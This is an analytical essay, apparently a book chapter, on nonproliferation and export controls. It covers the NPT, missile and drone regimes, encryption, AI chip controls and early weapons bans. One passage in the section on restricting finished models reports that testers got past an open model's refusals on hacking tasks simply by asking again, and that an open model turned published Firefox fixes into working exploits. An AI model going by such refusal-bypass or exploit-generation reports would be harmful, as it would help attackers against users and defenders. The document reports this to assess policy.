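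The number of states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that it works. Defense One (2015), an American defence news site, called the treaty's results "hard to deny" because 185 states had joined and renounced nuclear weapons. But most of those states could not have built a bomb, and many of the others did not want one.

### Attempts to isolate the cause

In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to measure what the NPT itself changed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely the country was to join the treaty from its observable characteristics. They then paired cases that looked alike, except that one country had joined and the other hadn't, and compared how often each group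 sought nuclear weapons. The estimated chance that a country sought them in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

The pairing is necessary because countries choose whether to join. If most of those that join never wanted a bomb, a simple comparison of members and outsiders will make even a treaty with no effect look effective. A hypothetical world might have 150 countries that never want a bomb and 20 keen ones, each of which seeks a bomb in one year out of ten. If 145 of the uninterested countries and only 5 of the keen ones join a treaty that has no effect, an average of 0.3 per cent of members and 7.5 per cent of outsiders will seek a bomb each year.

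Pairing solves this only if observable facts show how much a government wants the bomb. Rivalries and past wars are some evidence, but a government that wants the bomb has every reason to hide that. The CSIS review adds that a country's desire for the bomb can change after it joins. A government may sign sincerely, and a later one may regret signing but stay because leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty then restrains the country, even though the government that signed it didn't need restraining.

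Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured difference between treaty members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their result. This gives more reassurance about the direction of the effect than about its size. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There have been few nuclear programmes and governments hid most of them, so changing the starting date assigned to one or two can change a study's result. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question because no one can assign countries to the treaty at random.

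Kaplow (2015) disputes the objection's further assumption that a treaty is useless if it merely sorts countries. When there are several agreements to join or avoid, a country's choices together reveal something about its intentions. Intelligence agencies and exporters can then concentrate on the countries that stay out or refuse tougher inspections. That could make proliferation harder for those countries, even if the treaty changed no member's mind.

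*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that a selection effect makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Nearly every government that has suffered them has carried on with its nuclear programme, but these cases leave out the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred. From the late 1970s, American law made that threat credible. Governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection then had good reason not to start a programme, so the United States never had to punish them. Only isolated regimes went ahead, and they were the least likely to give in. Miller tested this argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

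The later targets fit his account. Highsmith (2023) names Iran, Iraq and North Korea as the main targets of American sanctions in recent decades. The timing is harder to interpret, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group also published its first rules in 1978 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was gaining members throughout the 1970s. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence for the effect of American pressure in general than for the effect of sanctions alone, because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection as well as its trade.

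### How four countries got the bomb anyway

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Israel built its bomb using a reactor that France agreed to supply in 1957. American officials visited the site during the 1960s, but Israel controlled what they saw. According to most historians, President Nixon agreed in 1969 to stop pressing Israel about its weapons as long as it kept quiet about them. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has any.

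Pakistan's nuclear program showed the limits of export controls. In the early 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought parts and materials piece by piece, and many of them were not yet on any control list. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

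Khan later sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, through a network of traders and workshops that extended to Malaysia and Dubai. A supplier group can't easily control sellers who make the parts themselves and don't belong to the group. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

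After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was created in response to India's first test, exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear plants to inspection. Supporters hoped the exemption would bring India closer to the nonproliferation system, and India opened more of its civilian reactors to inspection. But the exemption also gave countries that had given up the bomb to qualify for nuclear trade reason to question that decision.

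North Korea is a different kind of failure because it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1985. Inspectors did not arrive until 1992, and their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 to 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The inspectors did their job in North Korea, but attempts to punish the country afterwards failed. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, which made an attack very dangerous, and China did not want the regime to collapse. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) reports that after nearly three decades of sanctions North Korea was still producing enriched uranium and developing new missiles. It is the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty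 Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That may be literally true, but North Korea did much of the necessary work while still a member.

### Iran, from inspections to war

Iran is also a member, and says its programme is purely civilian. In 2015 it agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep only a small stock of it and to accept very close inspection, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and by 2021 was enriching to 60 per cent.

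On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war, which Trump said was meant to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. AP reported in late May that Iran still had not let inspectors into the sites the United States had bombed eleven months earlier. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of uranium enriched to 60 per cent within one month.

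The bombing may have destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but it left outsiders knowing less about the uranium. In September 2026 the French research institute Ifri, introducing its publication *"Remodeling" the Middle East?*, called the attack on Iran "a clear military and diplomatic failure". The diplomatic judgement is easier to support than the military one, because nobody can measure the damage to the programme without access to the sites. An earlier attack gives some reason for pessimism. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its weapons effort underground and greatly expanded it, and inspectors who visited over the following decade missed it.

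The war also weakens the assurance that governments are safe if they don't build a bomb. North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader in 2011. Iran stayed in the treaty, came close to a bomb without building one, and faced two bombing campaigns within a year. Another government might conclude that it should avoid enrichment, or that it should build a bomb quickly and in secret. The second conclusion is more tempting for a government that expects the United States to be hostile whatever it does.

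### The 2026 review conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. They decide by consensus, as the landmine negotiators did before some of them broke away. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without a final document, like the two before it. In 2015 the United States blocked a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying.

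This time the main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to the members because he could see they would not agree. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

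Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences can't ignore regional disputes but should stop concentrating on them. Following his advice might have produced a document in each of the three years, but it would not have removed the underlying disagreements. Viet himself said there were difficulties with more than one part of the text. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found in November that members were still divided over disarmament, proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

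A failed conference does not change any country's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty has no expiry date, inspections continue in most of the world, and no country has withdrawn since North Korea did. The war in Iran is probably a greater danger to the treaty than the conference's failure to agree on a document.

### An unjust club that may have worked

Many countries without nuclear weapons object that the five recognised powers have kept their side of the bargain badly. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now, but most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and none of the five has come close to giving up its arsenal. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New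 START* recounts that President Trump declined President Putin's offer to respect the treaty's main limits for another year and called for a new arrangement that would include China, which is enlarging its arsenal quickly. Trump has also threatened to resume nuclear tests. More than 70 countries have joined a separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

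Defenders of the NPT reply that countries without the bomb benefit from it too. Brazil and Argentina, for example, don't have to worry about each other building one. Each gives up a weapon but escapes an arms race, whatever the five powers do. The charge of injustice is largely accurate, but it doesn't show that the treaty restrained no one. Any success the treaty has had also doesn't make its disarmament promise less binding.

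It is less clear whether the broken promise makes proliferation more likely. Pakistan built its bomb because of India, and North Korea because of the United States and South Korea. Both would probably have continued even if the five powers had halved their arsenals again. The damage to inspections is easier to see. Brazil has long refused the Additional Protocol, citing the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as one reason.

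The evidence suggests that the club has done a good deal to keep the number of nuclear states low, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to the treaty, the suppliers, American threats or American protection. South Korea, for example, was subject to nearly all of these at once. Its government still relies on an American guarantee, but polls there now regularly find majority support for a South Korean bomb.

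## Supplier groups for missiles, encryption and AI chips

A South Korean bomb would need a missile to carry it. From 1979, an agreement with the United States limited the range of South Korea's missiles. It lasted in some form until 2021, when the United States yielded to a South Korean government alarmed by North Korea's arsenal. The United States lacks such leverage over most countries, so it has had to persuade other exporters not to sell them missiles.

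### How a supplier group buys time

The *Missile Technology Control Regime* (MTCR) is the exporters' agreement on missiles. The G7 countries negotiated it in secret and announced it in April 1987, and it now has 35 members. Like the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, they share a list of goods that companies may export only with a licence from their own government.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the regime's list has two parts. Category I covers complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, together with their main subsystems. Members should only rarely agree to sell these, and may never sell a factory for making them. Category II covers less sensitive items, many with civilian uses, which members have more freedom to sell. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted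 item if its government has warned that the buyer may want it for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members tell one another which sales they have refused, which makes it harder for a buyer to get the same item from another member.

Similar groups cover other goods. The Australia Group began after Iraq made poison gas from chemicals it had bought from Western companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional weapons and many dual-use goods, including encryption.

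None of these groups can keep a technology from a determined government forever. Alberque and Wright (2021) conclude in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* that a state willing to pay the costs of advanced missiles will probably get them, though the regime can make it wait longer and pay more. A buyer refused by members can look for a seller outside the group, smuggle the item or learn to make it, and the fastest of these routes determines how long the group delays the buyer.

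Suppose a government could buy a rocket engine openly within one year. If the supplier group refuses to sell, smuggling an engine would take three years, finding a seller outside the group four, and building one at home ten. The refusal delays the government by two years, because smuggling is the fastest option left. If customs officers stop the smuggling, the delay grows to three years. If the outside seller then joins the group, it grows to nine.

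How long a supplier group can delay the spread of a technology depends on how many suppliers there are, how hard the item is to copy and how widely it is traded for civilian use. Civilian trade matters because smugglers can hide a few shipments among thousands of legal ones, and because the exporting country loses sales whenever it refuses an export.

| Item | Suppliers outside the controls | Difficulty of copying | Civilian trade |
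|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Few, but willing to sell | High | Small, mostly space launch |
| Drones | Many | Low for simple models | Very large for parts |
| Encryption software | Anyone who can program | Almost none | Very large |
| Advanced AI chips | Few, mainly Huawei | Very high | Very large |
| Trained AI models | Several developers that publish theirs | High to train, almost none to copy | Very large |

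### Missiles and drones

Alberque and Wright credit the MTCR with helping to slow or stop several missile programmes. One was Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together in the 1980s with the help of European companies. Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s. The MTCR made the parts harder to buy, but Argentina also had a new government that wanted better relations with the United States. Alberque and Wright accept that diplomatic and economic pressure contributed to such successes.

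India shows how long a delay can last. In 1991 the Soviet space agency agreed to sell India liquid-hydrogen rocket engines and the knowledge to make them. The United States imposed sanctions the next year, and Russia then agreed to deliver only finished engines. India did not fly its own engine successfully until January 2014. But such engines are poorly suited to missiles, because crews cannot store the fuel in them for long. The delay held back India's satellite launchers, but its ballistic missile program continued.

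By Alberque and Wright's count, three countries had cruise missiles in 1987 and 23 had them in 2021. The 1987 figure presumably leaves out anti-ship missiles, which many navies already had. The increase doesn't prove that the regime failed, since more countries might have acquired cruise missiles without it. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a speech published by New Paradigms Forum, argues that members have sold far less than they otherwise would have, and that the worst proliferation has come from outsiders such as North Korea. Both claims are believable, but the second is also a criticism of the regime, because a single outsider willing to sell missiles to almost anyone, as North Korea is, can undo the restraint of many members.

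Drones strained the regime more than missiles did. Members extended their list to drones in 1992, fearing that governments would use drones to deliver chemical or biological weapons. By the 2010s many armies wanted large drones for surveillance and for firing small missiles. The American Reaper was big enough to fall into Category I, and the United States sold drones of that class only to Britain, France, Germany and Italy. China, which had promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but never joined, reportedly sold comparable drones to other countries.

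From 2017 the United States proposed looser rules for slower drones, but the MTCR's members could not agree on them. The regime decides by consensus, which once allowed Italy to block India's membership over the arrest of two Italian servicemen. In 2020 the United States began on its own to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the United States now reviews drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the regime has never covered. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to avoid leaving the market to Turkey and China. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper drones.

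Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but its best-known drone, the TB2, carries only about 150 kg, so the presumption of refusal never applied to it. The regime's founders set the limits with nuclear warheads in mind. They based the 300 km range on the Soviet Scud, which experts at the time regarded as roughly the least capable missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead, and the 500 kg payload on about what they assumed a simple warhead would weigh. Those limits made sense for nuclear missiles but work poorly for weapons that destroy a tank with a few kilograms of explosive.

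Smaller drones are even harder to control because their makers can buy most of the parts commercially. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) finds that debris from these weapons contains many foreign commercial components. Distributors probably sold many of them legally at first, and middlemen in countries with weak enforcement then diverted them.

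Analysts disagree about what to do next. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could make it easier to justify one for missiles. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that missiles and drones are now so widely available that the United States should help selected partners get better ones, which is roughly what he feared. Such help might strengthen those partners, but it would also give other exporters a reason to arm their own partners.

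### Why the United States gave up its encryption controls

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments needed encryption, and American law treated it as a munition. Then academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the government's science foundation from funding such research. In 1979 it began discussing its concerns in public. Vermeer credits those talks with a short-lived consensus, in which academics accepted that the NSA had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research.

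The internet ended that consensus. By the 1990s banks, hospitals and online shops all needed encryption, but American companies could generally export it only if the keys were short or the authorities could obtain a copy. A typical export product used 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion (2^40). In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle computers to test 100 billion keys an hour and found the right one in three and a half hours. Americans could already use 128-bit keys within the United States, and trying all of those at the same speed would have taken about 4 × 10^23 years.

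Foreign companies were free to sell stronger encryption, and individuals could copy it at no cost. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it was soon in use abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's entire code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. Anyone overseas could then scan the code back into a computer.

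In 1996 a report by the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Courts began to treat computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment, and software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals. In 2000 the government dropped most of the controls.

The controls may have let American intelligence read a good deal of traffic it would otherwise have missed, by slowing the spread of strong encryption. The value of that intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harm the controls did. Some of that harm lasted long after the rules ended. Programmers had built the weak "export-grade" option into common internet software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

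In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added software for breaking into computers to their export control list. Security researchers complained that the wording covered tools they share to fix flaws. The United States did not put the control into effect until 2022, and then only with broad exceptions.

### Chips for China

Export controls suit AI chips much better than encryption. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. No supplier group controls the chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. The United States therefore imposed its own controls, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of their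 chipmaking machines.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-licensing agency, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the rule a year later, partly because Nvidia had designed chips for China that exchanged data slowly enough to stay just within the original limits.

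The revised rule depends mainly on *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scoring about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. A precise limit is easy to enforce, but it also lets companies design chips to stay below it.

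Chips could still reach China through other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which let close allies buy freely and capped sales to most other countries. According to Hogan Lovells (2025), the rule also created worldwide controls on the weights of certain advanced models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but days earlier the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, which it said burdened American companies and insulted friendly governments.

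Quartz (2026) reports that this may have let Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips, Nvidia's more advanced generation, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the bureau said that such sales had required licences since 2023. If so, some exporters had misread or ignored the rules.

Washington then loosened the rules for China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the number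 of chips shipped to American customers.

By the end of May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including thousands for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military links. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance commented on the proposed conditions through Nvidia, though it is unclear whether officials adopted their suggestions.

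China's government blocked many of the chip sales that Washington had approved. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it withheld permission for large imports. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two-thirds of the number Washington had approved by May. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes that the company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

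### Smuggled and rented chips

The best-known smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of sending some of the chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 1 December he told a congressional committee under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

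Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Nvidia sells to computer makers, which build the chips into servers and sell them on, so it may not know the final owner. It now requires foreign companies that rent out computing power to use software that checks the location of their chips. The software covers just over 100,000 processors, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location tracking for advanced chips.

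Chinese companies can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting computing time. Data centres in Southeast Asia have sold them this time since the controls began, and until recently this was often legal. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to stop it. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and data centres anywhere need licences to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 750 H100s.

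The same article cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. China would have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, about 23 per cent of it abroad, and would add another 1.3 million in 2027, about half of that by renting. Tim Fist of the institute expects the rule to roughly halve remote access. If it halves the rented capacity China would have added in 2027, China will finish that year with the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s instead of 3 million, or about a tenth less, assuming that smuggling and Chinese production do not make up the difference.

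### Have the controls slowed Chinese models?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. Since then the best *open-weight models* (those whose weights anyone can download), many of them Chinese, have stayed close behind the leading American models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated their average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

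Chinese developers may have used the restricted chips, so a short lag is weaker evidence against the controls than it would be if they had managed without them. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded this about DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. If he is right, the controls did not stop these companies from using Blackwell chips, but the companies still wanted American chips badly enough to find a way round the controls. The patterns cannot show whether a company smuggled its chips or rented them abroad.

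There are other signs that the controls hurt. Tencent's president said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". *Chip-Exportkontrollen* relays a report that several Chinese laboratories now plan to wait a year or more between new models instead of six months. These are early reactions to a new rule, and companies that want it withdrawn have a reason to emphasise the damage.

The main argument against the controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers in the longer term. Huang says that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. Huawei has announced that its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The controls probably explain some of that haste. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its government held back H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. It seems unlikely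 that more American sales would have kept China dependent on American chips for long.

China can also restrict exports, and it dominates the supply of several minerals that electronics makers need. It had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

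The evidence suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China and have probably delayed its AI models somewhat, though the size of the delay is unknown. The US government has also changed the rules so often that no version has been tested for long.

### Keeping a finished model in few hands

A developer can also restrict access to a model after training it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after saying that the model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities. Anthropic has similarly restricted the cyber capabilities of its Mythos models.

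An AI developer can keep a model's weights on computers it controls and send customers only the model's answers. It can then watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards and cut off a customer, whereas a missile exporter has to rely on promises once the goods have left.

But the developer cannot stop others from publishing comparable models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can recall the copies. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

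AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how long restrictions on closed models can delay the spread of their hacking abilities. On 70 short hacking tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

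If a developer restricted a capability on 3 September 2026 and the lag stayed the same, open models would offer that capability on roughly these dates:

| Estimate of the lag | Length | Openly available from |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, May 2026 | 4 months | Early January 2027 |
| AISI, cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Early January to early April 2027 |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Early March to early April 2027 |

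The calculation assumes that the tests measure the capability that matters. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, because open models do worse on private tests. Doubling Epoch's four-month gap would move the first date to early May.

It also assumes that open developers will match a sudden jump as quickly as they matched steady progress. AISI declines to predict this for the jumps it saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4 months measure only how long ago closed models reached 51, and open models might need much longer to get from 51 to 60.

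Counting four to seven months from Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives a range of August to November, which can be partly checked. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot planned to publish at the end of July, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at hacking. The early end of the range therefore looks too optimistic about open models, and Epoch's longer estimate from October supports this.

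Finally, the lag depends on whether developers keep publishing model weights. American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models, and Chinese companies with less computing power may release fewer of them. Either could lengthen the lag, though American restrictions would not stop people elsewhere from downloading the models.

An openly available capability may also be cheap. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Defenders therefore have a few months to find weaknesses, repair them and get the repairs to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which an open model, GLM-5.3, analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned the fixes into working attacks for six releases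 of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

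## Weapons ruled out before they were built

Export controls slow the spread of a technology that somebody already has. Governments can also renounce a weapon before any army depends on it.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a weapon is easier to ban before it is built in some ways and harder in others. Governments have no stocks to destroy and no war plans that rely on the weapon, and nobody inside the armed forces has an interest in defending it. Fear of an arms race may also make governments keen to agree. But they don't yet know how useful the weapon would be, and some will refuse to give up something that might win a war. Governments may also underestimate how terrible it would be, as they did with gas and nuclear weapons until armies used them. Drafters also have to describe a weapon that engineers haven't finished designing.

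### Balloons and gas at The Hague

In 1899 the delegates who banned expanding bullets at The Hague also agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. They worried that balloons could cross the front line and bomb cities indiscriminately. They had no reason to think that a bomb from a balloon caused worse wounds than a shell from a cannon. William Crozier, an American officer, proposed the time limit. He argued against a permanent ban because, although balloons were still too inaccurate to be of much use, a better airship might one day shorten wars.

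The ban had lapsed by the time of the second Hague conference in 1907, four years after the first aeroplane flight. Delegates renewed it, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. The renewed ban applied only if every country in a war had joined it, so it bound nobody in the First World War.

The 1907 conference also forbade armies to bombard undefended towns "by whatever means", which included aircraft. On land, a town is undefended if troops can march in without a fight, so shelling it achieves nothing. This definition is of little use to an aircraft's crew, who cannot occupy a town and may want to hit a factory inside it. The delegates also did not foresee how hard it would be to defend a city against air attack.

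A month into the war, according to Scharre and Lamberth, a German airship attacked the Belgian city of Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Liège was a fortress, so the attack did not clearly break the rule on undefended towns. Germany later raided Britain 51 times with airships and 27 times with aeroplanes. The raids terrified Londoners and killed about 1,400 people, far fewer than the 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died in the war. The head of the Royal Air Force later claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing did 20 times as much damage to morale as to property. Governments drafted fuller rules for air warfare in 1923 but never adopted them. By then, several air forces believed that bombing cities could win a war.

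The 1899 declaration on gas had a different weakness. It covered only the gas weapon the delegates expected, a projectile whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed it partly because nobody had properly tested such a shell, so the delegates could not know what they were giving up. The irritant shells that Germany fired in October 1914 also contained shrapnel, so Germany could argue that spreading gas was not their sole object. It defended the gas canisters it used at Ypres by saying they were not projectiles, an argument that Scharre and Lamberth call technically correct but clearly contrary to the spirit of the ban.

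### Orbit, the seabed and the weather

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and from putting any weapon or military base on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union could probably have put a nuclear bomb in orbit by then. Both were launching heavy satellites, and in 1962 the United States had exploded a nuclear weapon 400 km above the Pacific, which damaged several satellites.

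States had less reason to want bombs in orbit than missiles on submarines. A bomb in low orbit passes near its target only at certain times, the enemy can track it, and bringing it down accurately takes a lot of fuel. A submarine can hide and launch its missiles at any time.

From 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a weapon that fell just outside the ban. These missiles could enter orbit and come down before circling the Earth once, which would have let them approach the United States from the south, where it had few radars. American officials accepted that the missiles did not violate the treaty. The two governments agreed to ban them in a 1979 treaty that never took effect, and the Soviet Union retired them a few years later.

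A more serious test began in 2024, when the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on all countries to respect the 1967 treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty does not prohibit developing such a weapon. The weapon would have more military value now than in 1967 because thousands of small satellites circle the earth, and some of them carry the Ukrainian army's communications. Shooting them down one at a time would be hopeless, but a single nuclear explosion could disable many of them.

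The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids countries to place weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military installations there and to open everything on the seabed to inspection. The United States refused because inspectors would have had access to the underwater sensors it relied on to track submarines. This is another example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. The two sides settled on a narrower ban that each country checks through its own observation. The Americans argued that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too large and elaborate to hide easily.

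Either country could probably have built a launcher on the seabed, but a submarine could carry the same missiles and also move, so the ban has faced little pressure. Russia says it tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, in October 2025. The treaty doesn't cover Poseidon because it travels through the water rather than resting on the seabed. The treaty also doesn't protect pipelines and cables, although damage to them has caused most of the recent alarm about the seabed.

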